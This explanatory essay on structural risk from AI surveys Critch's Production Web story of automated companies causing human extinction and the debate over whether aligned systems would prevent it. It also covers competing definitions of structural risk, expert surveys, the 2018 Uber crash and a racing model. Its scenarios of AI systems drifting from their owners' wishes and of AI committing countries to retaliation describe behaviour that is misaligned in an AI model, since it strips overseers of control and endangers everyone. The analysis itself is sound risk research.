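In version 1c, some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments find no way to do so short of civil war. Version 1d compresses the story into a couple of years. It begins when a company releases bargaining software to promote its digital currency. Other developers use the software to build automated organisations, which soon have deals with almost every major company. Every version ends in the same extinction.

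Critch gives two explanations of this ending. One is that many agents destroyed humanity together, each playing a significant part and none being primarily responsible. The other is that competitive pressure to produce gradually excluded people from controlling the world and then from existing. He regards these explanations as compatible, like chemical and biological descriptions of the same body, but the first suggests giving every agent strong preferences against human extinction, while the second suggests reducing the pressure and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. He thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary.

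Critch's versions of the story make the concept clear, but they cannot show that the real economy works this way. He changed which jobs are automated first and what the banks do, but kept the competition and the failure to control it, so every version had to end the same way. A later reviewer, who assigned the post to everyone they mentored, objected that the stories assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Large companies can often stay inefficient for years, and customers may rebel. The reviewer expected that more work on the scenarios could address most of these factors, but they matter for the claim of robustness because every source of slack in the market weakens the control loop.

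### Whether aligned AI would break the loop

The most serious objections in the comments under Critch's post were that the story depends on ordinary misalignment. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, pointed out that the management assistants do not serve their owners' goals, and suggested that the disaster would not happen if they did. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asked how a company could end up failing to benefit its shareholders if every machine in it was trying to benefit them. He also asked why an aligned chief executive would not explain to the board where things were heading. If food and oxygen were running short, he expected aligned systems to work as hard at securing them as they had at building factories.

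Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his account, an automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, and its rivals are holding fewer, so the board tells the system to act without meeting first. Even if the system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wants the others to stop doing this, but they fail to agree, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Critch called the system "highly aligned" because it did what its board asked in the circumstances. He described the outcome as a failure of bargaining between boards.

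Christiano answered that a system that keeps people happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want is a central example of misalignment. The two men were therefore partly using one word for different things. But they also disagreed about how much a company would lose by continuing to look after people, which Christiano thought was very little. He estimated that if everyone else saved 99% of their income and he saved only 95%, his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew ten-thousandfold. Taking care of humanity would take only a small part of that economy. If he is right, companies that care about people would survive competition for a very long time, and the control loop would be too weak to matter.

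Critch accepted that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny but expected the early advantage of ignoring them to be larger. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A faction in one of them favours efficiency above everything else, and its companies do so well that the other culture copies them to keep up. Each step is too small to alarm the leaders on either side. Christiano asked why the ruthless faction would be better at gaining influence, given that people who care about human welfare can also invest for the future. Critch answered that factions with simple, shared aims would find it easier to make deals with one another. Christiano could not see why competing companies would share their profits or discoveries merely because they all wanted to produce more, and asked for a concrete example. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each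 other less if both gained. This shows that such deals are possible, but not that ruthless companies would be better at making them.

Another objection was that aligned AI would help people notice the danger and coordinate against it. Carl Shulman argued that if AI systems were aligned well enough not to lie about an approaching extermination, they would warn the governments of the major powers. Those governments already regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons. They are few enough to bargain, and rich enough to sacrifice a lot and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman thought their incentive would resemble their incentive to avoid nuclear war, which is much stronger than their incentive to slow climate change. He allowed that this could change if AI let tiny companies or countries match the great powers. Another commenter asked why the automated chief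 executives, each seeing the same problem, would not propose an agreement themselves.

Critch put the chance of involuntary human extinction through this kind of competition between cultures at 10% or more this century, against at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power. These were personal estimates, not based on a model. Shulman conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably would not. Another commenter described a scenario in which nobody knowingly takes such a risk. Military leaders hand decisions to AI systems that mean well but are poor at strategy, and these systems commit their countries to automatic retaliation, sincerely believing it is safe. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly delegate so much to systems so bad at forecasting the result. The commenter was less sure, because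 leaders might see the systems excel at other tasks and assume they were good at this one too.

Shulman's argument is persuasive about the last stages of the Production Web, when the danger is plain and a few governments could still act. It is weaker about the early stages, because advisers can only warn about a catastrophe they can foresee, and a government that believes the warning may still wait for its rival to move first. Kosoy and Christiano have a stronger case about the story as Critch wrote it, since he says there that the companies' true objectives are opaque products of training that turn out to be incompatible with human survival.

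Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research at the time, said that the story needs failures of both alignment and coordination, and that it would no longer be very plausible if either became much less severe. Critch accepted this summary. The Production Web is therefore a case of both structural risk and misalignment. Aligning one company's system would not stop the web, so the story passes the single-actor counterfactual. But a single laboratory might discover a cheap method of alignment that every company was happy to adopt. That laboratory would then have changed every company's behaviour without being a government, which makes it even harder to separate the actors in a structure from the people who can alter it.

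### Two hard cases

Suppose ten terrorists who have never heard of one another each have a 20% chance of using AI to create a devastating pathogen. As with the ten developers, stopping one of them lowers the total risk only from 89% to 87%, so the risk counts as structural under the single-actor counterfactual. Yet this is plainly misuse, and if it counts as structural, so does almost any crime that enough people might commit.

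One response is to accept both labels. The test identifies something useful here, because arresting the terrorists one at a time will not be enough, while restricting access to the relevant AI capabilities could lower all ten chances together. Another response is to require some interaction between the actors, as Shah and colleagues do by limiting structural risks to harms from "multi-agent dynamics". But the ten developers in the invented example do not interact either, so that condition would exclude them along with the terrorists. Critch's concept also excludes the terrorists, unless some movement recruits a replacement for each one the police arrest. In that case there is a control loop, and it seems natural to call the threat structural as well as malicious.

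The opposite problem arises when only one company can build a dangerous system. Suppose its investors want a quick return, so it cuts its testing short and creates a 20% risk of catastrophe. The risk would fall to zero if the company behaved differently, so the risk fails the test. But commercial incentives are driving it, and most people who use the term would probably want to call it structural. The Uber crash is a similar case, because Uber could have left the emergency brake on regardless of what its competitors were doing.

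The counterfactual definition can still count the risk as structural if the actors are individual people rather than companies. If an engineer insists on more testing, a colleague may sign the release instead, and investors may replace a chief executive who sides with the engineer. No individual can then change the outcome much, even though the company as a whole could. Anyone using the definition therefore has to say which kind of actor they mean. If the chief executive owns the company outright and nobody can remove her, she can change the outcome herself, and only a definition based on incentives would count the risk as structural.

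A risk can also fail the test because the harm requires several actors together. Suppose a disaster happens only if a developer releases a faulty system, a regulator approves it and a hospital network relies on it without a backup. A change by any one of the three would prevent the disaster. All three might have been under pressure to cut costs, but the test would not detect that pressure, because it detects alternative routes to a harm, not causes that must combine.

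### Converging hazards

In *Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, "convergence" has a different meaning: AI meeting other hazards. The work came out of meetings on biosecurity, cyber operations, nuclear risk and the military use of AI, which this American policy organisation held with the Future of Life Institute. For example, an AI system that helps a researcher analyse biological data may also make a harmful experiment easier for someone else. Neither Zwetsloot and Dafoe nor Critch used the word "convergence" for the idea that many routes lead to one harm.

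The Federation of American Scientists analyses these combinations with a formula from national security, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat covers the actors who might do harm and their capabilities, vulnerability covers weaknesses in technology and institutions, and consequence is the damage that follows. AI may raise all three by giving attackers new abilities, making systems more opaque and leaving less time to respond. Because the formula multiplies the three factors, the risk would almost double if each rose by a quarter.

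The organisation also concludes that AI risk does not belong to any single domain or threat actor and emerges from how capable tools interact with institutions. This resembles the structural perspective, and some risks fit both uses of the word, but others fit only one. A lone terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen is a clear case of converging hazards, but if nobody else could do the same, stopping him would remove the whole risk. The Production Web has many routes to the same outcome and does not require a pathogen, cyberattack or nuclear weapon.

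## Whether structural risk is a class of risks or a way of analysing any risk

Definitions by intent, by fault and by the single-actor counterfactual are all meant to separate structural risks from other risks, and each misclassifies some clear cases. This separation may not be necessary. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Sam Clarke with Jess Whittlestone, 2022) describes structural risk as "first and foremost" a perspective, rather than a fixed list or category.

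Someone who takes this perspective looks for structural causes, which Clarke and Whittlestone define as incentives that make even competent and well-intentioned actors more likely to do something harmful. Similarly, a doctor can ask about the social causes of any disease without dividing diseases into social and medical ones.

Clarke and Whittlestone found this reading helpful because they had been confused about where the category ended. For example, a developer who skimps on safety because of competition might cause a classic accident with a structural cause. They had also seen other writers use the term for different ideas. They thought this did not matter much to someone who only wanted to say that technology can do harm without malice or incompetence. But anyone who wants to say how much existential risk is structural, or how much effort structural risk deserves, has to specify which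 concept they mean.

### Two groups of examples

Clarke and Whittlestone still thought the perspective drew attention to two interesting groups of risks. The first, "AI risks with structural causes", corresponds to the effect of existing structures on AI in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 article. The second, "'Non-AI' risks partly caused by AI", corresponds to AI's effect on structures. In this second group, the immediate cause of the harm need not involve AI. Clarke and Whittlestone's eight examples show that both groups overlap with accidents and misuse.

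| Group | Example | Malice or incompetence, according to the post |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks with structural causes | Engineers switch off an Uber car's emergency brake so that the car will not look worse than its rivals | Some incompetence |
| AI risks with structural causes | Researchers release language models for the sake of reputation or publication rules, and others use them for mass misinformation | Malice by those who produce the misinformation |
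| AI risks with structural causes | People gradually hand control to AI systems to stay competitive | Neither |
| Non-AI risks partly caused by AI | Cheap misinformation makes people distrust what they read online, so societies respond badly to a global crisis | Some malice |
| Non-AI risks partly caused by AI | AI speeds up risky science such as biotechnology, and bad actors get hold of the results | Some malice |
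| Non-AI risks partly caused by AI | AI helps states find and sabotage one another's nuclear launch facilities, which makes nuclear war more likely | Neither is necessary |
| Non-AI risks partly caused by AI | Surveillance becomes more rewarding and privacy erodes | Neither is necessary |
| Non-AI risks partly caused by AI | AI favours large companies and markets become more monopolistic | Neither is necessary |

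Half of the examples therefore need neither malice nor incompetence, though some of these judgements are debatable. A commenter found it hard to believe that the Uber engineers did not realise they were making the car less safe, and thought they had chosen looking good over safety. Clarke agreed that the crash was not simply an accident. Surveillance is malicious when a government tracks its critics to jail them, though it need not be when a shop tracks its customers to sell them more. States that sabotage each other's launch sites mean to harm a rival, even if they regard the sabotage as self-defence.

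Misinformation from language models appears in both groups. Researchers' incentives help to explain why the models spread, and their spread then changes the incentives of propagandists. The final harm might be a badly handled pandemic. Clarke and Whittlestone think it plausible that a lack of information sources trusted across party lines made people more hesitant about vaccines and masks during Covid-19. The two groups are awkward as classes of whole risks because they can describe different parts of the same sequence of events.

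The group of non-AI risks has a clearer boundary, because one can at least ask whether the harm could happen without AI as an immediate cause. A nuclear war that human leaders start with ordinary missiles would belong to this group. The other group has no such test, because nearly everyone who builds AI responds to some incentive. Clarke and Whittlestone accept that one could define structural risks as those where structural causes are especially important, but warn that this class would have vague boundaries.

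Recent writers use the term in both ways. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats some structural risks as neither accidents nor misuse, and others as shaping both. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) lists structural risks beside misuse, mistakes and misalignment, and describes those from AI agents (systems that act by using software tools) as mostly theoretical so far. That may be true of a class of harms from replacing human operators on a large scale, but it would be wrong about structural causes in general, since they contributed to the Uber crash in 2018.

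The choice of meaning can affect what an auditor examines. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on leading AI companies, does not design its list of risks around structural ones, though it does not oppose auditing them. An auditor can reasonably leave risks such as monopoly and the erosion of privacy to others. But an auditor who also ignores structural causes may never ask whether a release deadline led a company to skip a test.

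### Kilian's three categories

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, treats structural risks as a distinct category and tries to classify them. He defines them as the dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within the wider "sociotechnical system", the network of people, organisations and technology that affect one another. These dynamics include incentives, inequalities of power and feedback loops. His definition is broader than the definition of structural causes in the clarifications, which mentions only incentives. If two states stop trusting each other's weapons systems, the loss of trust can itself count as a structural risk under Kilian's definition. The definition also makes a structural risk a process rather than a harm or the probability of one.

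Kilian adds feedback loops to Clarke's two groups, making three categories. One of these, the antecedent structural cause, is a feature of society that exists before the dangerous AI system does. His main example is the custom among software developers of publishing their work openly. This custom encourages companies to release powerful models in full, and an adversary can then remove the safeguards with a little extra training.

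An antecedent AI system cause begins with the technology. Kilian's example is the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which may gradually make users' preferences more extreme and so polarise politics. He reports that many people believe this but does not show that it happens.

The last category, "deleterious feedback loops", covers processes in which each step encourages the next. For example, companies hurry to release AI systems to stay ahead of competitors, governments invest more in AI for national security, and that money speeds up the companies' race. Kilian gives loops their own category because he thinks they can be the main drivers of catastrophic risk.

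Kilian admits that sorting risks in this way is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", because each interaction sets off others. In his example of open publication, a company releases a model because of a custom, which is a structural cause. The model lowers the skill that an attacker needs, which is an AI system cause. Governments may respond to the new attackers by rushing untested AI into their defences, which is again a structural cause. The category therefore depends on where the analyst starts. Feedback loops do not determine the category either, since Kilian writes that all structural risks involve them.

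The class also overlaps with misuse. Kilian mentions the use of AI to design a bioweapon when he explains AI system causes, and he says that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. He later concedes that structural risks "can be framed more clearly as a perspective", and cites Clarke. So he and Clarke disagree less than their opening definitions suggest.

Kilian's more useful idea may be to measure the conditions rather than sort the risks. He identifies trust, power and incentives as the main drivers, and traces them from individuals and companies up to states and the whole world. He proposes an index with four parts: how fast AI spreads, how far companies and armed forces integrate it, what governments do about it, and how much people and organisations depend on it. An analyst would put every measure on a common scale, such as 1 to 100, and calculate a total for a country or the world.

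Kilian acknowledges that the index would not estimate any specific risk. It would be more like a measure of a slope's steepness, which helps predict avalanches but not who will trigger them. But the total would depend on how much weight the analyst gave each part, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to check the weights against.

### How much existential risk is structural

Clarke and Whittlestone treated structure as a perspective that anyone can apply to any risk, so they argued that it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural. Yet Krueger, who objected to treating accidents and misuse as a dichotomy, claimed in 2023 that "the large majority of AI x-risk is 'structural'", like climate change. In the next sentence he recommended Clarke and Whittlestone's clarifications as a good primer. Kilian even cites Clarke alongside Krueger for the view that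 most AI risks are inherently structural.

Krueger's evidence was that incentives appear even in stories about AI systems that escape human control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to describe how AI could destroy humanity, is known for such stories, and Krueger pointed out that they are full of races and of teams that find excuses to cut corners. Krueger also said that structural risk can involve out-of-control AI. He therefore seems to be claiming that incentives contribute to most of the risk, including the risk from misalignment. This may well be true, but technical failure could also contribute to most of the risk.

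Suppose the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is 10%. Without competition between developers, it would be 4%. If competition continued but a certain technical flaw were fixed, it would be 2%. Ending competition would therefore remove 60% of the risk and fixing the flaw would remove 80%, which adds up to 140%.

The six points and the eight points can add up to more than the total of ten because at least four points are counted in both. Either change alone would prevent the catastrophes those shared points represent. For example, competition might lead a company to release a system before anyone has found the flaw. Krueger could therefore say that most of the risk is structural, an engineer could say that most of it is technical, and both would be correct.

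Credit can be divided so that the shares add up, but only by adopting a convention. Suppose that making both changes would leave a risk of 1%. Ending competition first removes six percentage points, and fixing the flaw then removes three more. Fixing the flaw first removes eight, and ending competition then removes only one. Competition's share of the nine points is therefore two-thirds or one-ninth, depending on the order. One convention is to average over the two orders, which gives competition 3.5 points and the flaw 5.5. These figures would usually change if someone added a third cause, such as weak regulation.

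One can still compare how far each intervention lowers the risk. In the example, fixing the flaw lowers it by eight points and ending competition lowers it by six. Clarke and Whittlestone recommend this kind of comparison instead of proportions. Krueger's claim also makes sense if it means that removing the bad incentives would remove most of the risk, but he would have to say what would replace them. A government monopoly might reduce the risk by a different amount than a treaty that slowed every developer, and it might bring its own dangers. Krueger gave no estimate for either.

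The choice of project depends on how likely each one is to work as well as on the size of the reduction. If a research programme has a 10% chance of fixing the flaw, it removes 0.8 points in expectation, while a treaty campaign with a 20% chance of ending competition removes 1.2. At the same cost, the campaign would be the better choice, even though competition has the smaller share.

Probabilities do add up when they describe separate outcomes instead of overlapping causes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides existential risk in this way. With E for an existential outcome and C for a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, the total is

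P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

The second term includes a gradual and permanent loss of human power without any such catastrophe. If the first term were 7% and the second 3%, the total would be 10%. Misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competition can each contribute to both terms, so the division does not measure how much any of them matters. The first term covers cases where both the catastrophe and the existential outcome happen, whether or not the catastrophe caused the outcome.

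### Surveys of researchers

Surveys can show which outcomes researchers expect, though it is harder to learn from them how much researchers blame structure. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, most of them at leading organisations in the field. They received 75 responses, a rate of 56%. Each respondent had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and then give the probability of five scenarios, with an option for anything else:

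- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Several AI systems that developers have accidentally trained to seek influence fail catastrophically, and humans die out or lose all influence.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- Humans fight a war that would not have become an existential catastrophe without AI.
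- Someone deliberately misuses AI, outside a war of that kind.

The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for other scenarios was 20%. But respondents disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about a fair die).

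None of the scenarios is labelled "structural". War fits the group of non-AI risks partly caused by AI, and the clarifications give the scenario about easily measured goals as an example of a structural cause. But competition could also lead a company to release the single hostile system. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios with misaligned AI, and the survey did not measure how much of that depended on competition, so it does not test Krueger's claim about causes.

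In 2023 a reader tried to derive priorities from the results, and calculated that work on cooperation might be only about half as important as work on the hard problem of alignment. Clarke doubted the inference because the respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and some kinds of cooperation would probably make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. He thought comparing specific plans would be much more useful. The reader replied that the overlap did not look large and that broad comparisons take much less work. They do take less work, but one intervention can reduce several risks even if the scenarios do not overlap.

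*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* counted an existential catastrophe as "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where a copy was posted, noticed that this technically includes a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AGI would have prevented, had anyone built one. A co-author replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so. Another commenter objected to combining harm from too much AI with harm from too little, because the remedies are very different.

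The results are also old, since the respondents answered more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. Their opinions were already changing, and 69% had lowered their probability for the single hostile system since entering the field. Newer evidence on the same question is scarce. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, still reported a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible.

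In a much larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked about competition directly, though not about existential risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. The experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took extra precautions. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so much of it would fall far short of an existential catastrophe. The experts gave dangerous AI capabilities the same average severity score, but a somewhat higher chance of catastrophe, at 21.5%.

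These percentages are not shares of a total, since the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a chance of at least 10%, which adds up to at least 180%. Saeri and colleagues describe competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe systems. The harm would have to come from what those systems did, such as a cyberattack, so it could also count under another heading.

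The study's estimates for a future with pragmatic precautions come closer to a useful comparison. The experts' estimate for competitive dynamics fell to between 5% and 10%, while their estimate for dangerous capabilities stayed above 10%. If the experts are right, precautions could remove a good part of the risk from competition. But the estimate covers a whole package of measures, so it does not show which of them would reduce the risk.

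Survey results look much neater when respondents must choose a single cause. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models, not people, to choose a primary cause from the four in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. "Rogue AI" made up 88% of the answers and "AI race" 10%. Kauk thinks the answers probably echo the models' training data, so they are poor evidence about the risk itself. The options overlap. "AI race" covers competition that compels people to deploy unsafe AI or hand over control, and "rogue AI" covers the difficulty of controlling it. A race that ends in a loss of control fits both, but the format allowed only one answer. Even if human experts had given these answers, the 10% would not mean that competition was involved in only a tenth of the risk.

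### Describing each risk on several dimensions

An analyst can describe a risk on several dimensions instead of assigning it to one class. The 2026 edition of *The AI risk repository* does this for 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents. For each risk, it records intent, whether the cause is a human or an AI system, and whether the harm happens before or after deployment. Of the risks described in enough detail to code, 42% were attributed to AI systems and 38% to humans. Most of the rest were coded as "other", which covers both interactions between humans and AI and unclear descriptions, so the share coded as "other" is not a measure of how many risks are structural.

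The repository also sorts risks by subject into 24 subdomains, the same 24 risks that the Delphi experts rated. None is called structural, and the relevant material is spread across several of them, including competitive dynamics, governance failure, concentration of power and multi-agent risks. A user can collect this material without first deciding what "structural" means.

But coding also loses information. The compilers excluded some descriptions as too broad, such as "damage to political and economic institutions", which sounds like the kind of harm people call structural. They also say that the repository does not capture interactions between risks. If competition makes an accident more likely, the repository can list both without recording the connection, which is what most interests anyone taking a structural perspective.

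*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Ze Shen Chin, describes risks along seven dimensions and uses "structural" for the non-linear end of one of them, linearity. A linear risk follows a direct path to harm, while a non-linear one involves feedback and cascades. The other dimensions include intent, competence, polarity (whether the harm comes from one agent or from many interacting) and order (whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of one). Of the six catastrophic risks in the paper, Chin classifies only gradual loss of control and geopolitical risk as non-linear.

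These dimensions help explain why definitions of structural risk conflict. The "multi-agent dynamics" that Shah and colleagues describe concern polarity, Kilian's feedback loops concern linearity, and the non-AI risks in the clarifications mostly concern order. A risk can be structural in one of these senses but not another. For example, Chin classifies environmental risk from AI's energy use as linear, although Krueger used climate change as the model of a structural risk.

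Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective, and the dimensions are also hard to apply. Chin classifies the order of gradual loss of control as variable in the paper's discussion but as first-order in the summary. Chin also classifies biological and other weapons of mass destruction as intentional, single-agent and linear, which leaves out the publishing customs that, according to Kilian, help attackers get powerful models.

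Chin's pathway models could supply what the labels leave out. They trace a risk step by step from a hazard to an event to harm, and show where someone could intervene. For biological weapons, the path starts with the development and deployment of an AI design tool. Measures near the start would limit what the tool can do, and later ones would make a pandemic less likely or less severe. An analyst could extend the path backwards to include the pressure to build and publish the tool, which would apply the structural perspective to a clear case of misuse without reclassifying it as a structural risk.

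The main definitions, including Critch's neighbouring concept, differ both in what kind of thing they describe and in how to recognise it.

| Author | Year | What kind of thing it is | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | 2019 | A perspective on any risk | Do incentives and surroundings matter more than one agent's behaviour? |
| Critch | 2021 | A process, under the name "robust agent-agnostic process" | Would the result be much the same if different agents carried out the steps? |
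| Clarke and Whittlestone | 2022 | A perspective that picks out two overlapping groups of risks | Do incentives make even competent, well-meaning actors more likely to cause harm? |
| Krueger | 2023 | A class that contains most existential risk from AI | No explicit test; climate change is the model |
| Kilian | 2024 | A set of dynamics in three connected categories | Does a social structure, an AI system's wider influence or a feedback loop lie behind the immediate danger? |
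| Shah and colleagues | 2025 | One of four overlapping risk areas | Would the harm still have happened after a change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls? (Other wordings concern fault, intent and speed.) |
| *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* | 2025 | One end of one dimension out of seven | Does the harm arise mainly through feedback, cascades or other non-linear paths? |

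## How competition shapes decisions about AI safety

Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the Uber crash of March 2018 to show how incentives can lead capable people to accept danger. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators and journalists examined the crash in detail, so readers can check how much of it competitive pressure explains.

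### The Uber crash

According to the 2019 article, commentators first blamed the car's "incredibly brittle" vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned emergency braking off because they didn't want the car to look worse than its rivals and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

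The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finished its own investigation nine months after the article appeared. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a more complicated account, because the car had two emergency braking systems, one that Volvo had fitted at the factory and one in Uber's driving software.

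Uber switched off Volvo's system whenever its own software was driving. Both companies thought the two systems' radars would probably interfere with each other because they used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Uber's software could brake, but it waited one second before braking hard because Uber was worried about false alarms. After that second, it braked hard only if doing so could prevent the collision. If hard braking could only make the collision less severe, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

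| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switches between "vehicle" and "other", and discards the record of her movement at each switch |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will stay in the next lane |
| 1.5 | The software classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
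| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and begins its one-second wait |
| 0.2 | The wait ends, and the software sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away |

The 2019 article was therefore right that the sensors picked Herzberg up early, but much of the failure was technical, so the commentators who blamed the vision system had a point. The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding it would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. Its designers had not prepared it for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the operators said they routinely encountered them. Volvo's system might still have saved her. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked ideally, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

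Of the individuals involved, the operator was most clearly at fault. Her job was to watch the road, but she was streaming a television show on her phone, against company rules, and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, though its rules forbid it to assign blame. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's own decision to cross there. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, refused to call the crash an "accident" because it was predictable and avoidable. Krueger makes a similar complaint about the word.

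The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). Zwetsloot and Dafoe had used almost the same image. But the NTSB did not mention competition in any of its 19 findings.

The evidence of pressure comes mainly from a 2018 Business Insider investigation, based on interviews with seven current and former employees and on internal emails. The unit's leaders wanted to give the new chief executive a smooth demonstration ride, and feared losing their well-paid jobs if he closed the project. In November 2017, a product document set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a big year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off sudden braking and swerving.

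The engineers' email gave safety as the reason, saying that a sudden manoeuvre could be dangerous if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. One employee pointed out that gentler driving might also make the ride smoother. The timing is suspicious, but the email is consistent with what Uber later told the NTSB about false alarms. The 2019 article stated too confidently that the engineers turned off the brake to avoid looking worse than their rivals.

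There is better evidence that pressure influenced Uber's decision in the autumn of 2017 to reduce the crew of each test car from two people to one. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it put more test cars on the road, and employees told Business Insider that it let the company record more miles without hiring twice as many drivers. The industry treated miles driven without human help as a measure of progress, and Uber later acknowledged that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives". A second person in the car could have watched for hazards and would have made it much harder for the driver to stream a television show.

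Uber was also far behind its competitors. Its cars reportedly struggled to reach a target of 13 miles between operator interventions, while Waymo had reported more than 5,500 miles and General Motors more than 1,200 in California, according to another Business Insider article. The companies may have counted interventions differently, but a gap this large would probably worry managers.

Competitive pressure probably made the crash more likely, but Uber still had a choice. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and kept Volvo's system on, after changing the frequency of its own radars to stop the interference. It also lowered the cars' maximum speed from 45 mph to 25 mph. Uber made these changes while its main rivals, which had never stopped testing, were still ahead.

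### A model of the race

The crash is an example of one company responding to pressure, but competitors also respond to each other. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a race in which teams take resources away from safety to win, even though they know their systems could threaten human existence. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* explains, each company that cuts testing puts pressure on the rest to do the same. They all end up with less safety than they wanted and in roughly the same positions in the race.

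Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's system matters. The model has five parts:

- Each of n teams has a level of skill, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1.
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution costs some speed.
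- The winner avoids disaster with probability s, which leaves a probability of disaster of 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely.

The letter e stands for enmity, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains as how bad a team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. If e is 1, the team thinks the two are equally bad. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins as long as the winner is safe.

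Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. Suppose the teams know nobody's skill, not even their own, and all choose the same safety level. Each then wins with probability 1/n. A team that raises s slightly benefits from the extra safety only if it wins, so the gain is proportional to 1/n. Its chance of winning falls in proportion to 1/μ, and winning is worth es more to it than losing. The gain and the loss balance when

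s = μ/(ne),

or s is 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With more teams, each has less chance of winning and so less reason to make its own system safe. Greater enmity makes winning more valuable. A wider range of skill makes the race safer, because a small cut in safety is then less likely to change who wins.

If everyone's skill is public, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be almost s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win, where e is enmity. Overtaking is therefore better for the runner-up if es is greater than Δ, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4 and the probability of disaster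 is 60%. With the same enmity and a lead of 0.5, the leader can be completely safe.

When each team knows only its own skill, it chooses s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)), so the least skilled teams take the most risk. The table gives the average probability of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
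| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

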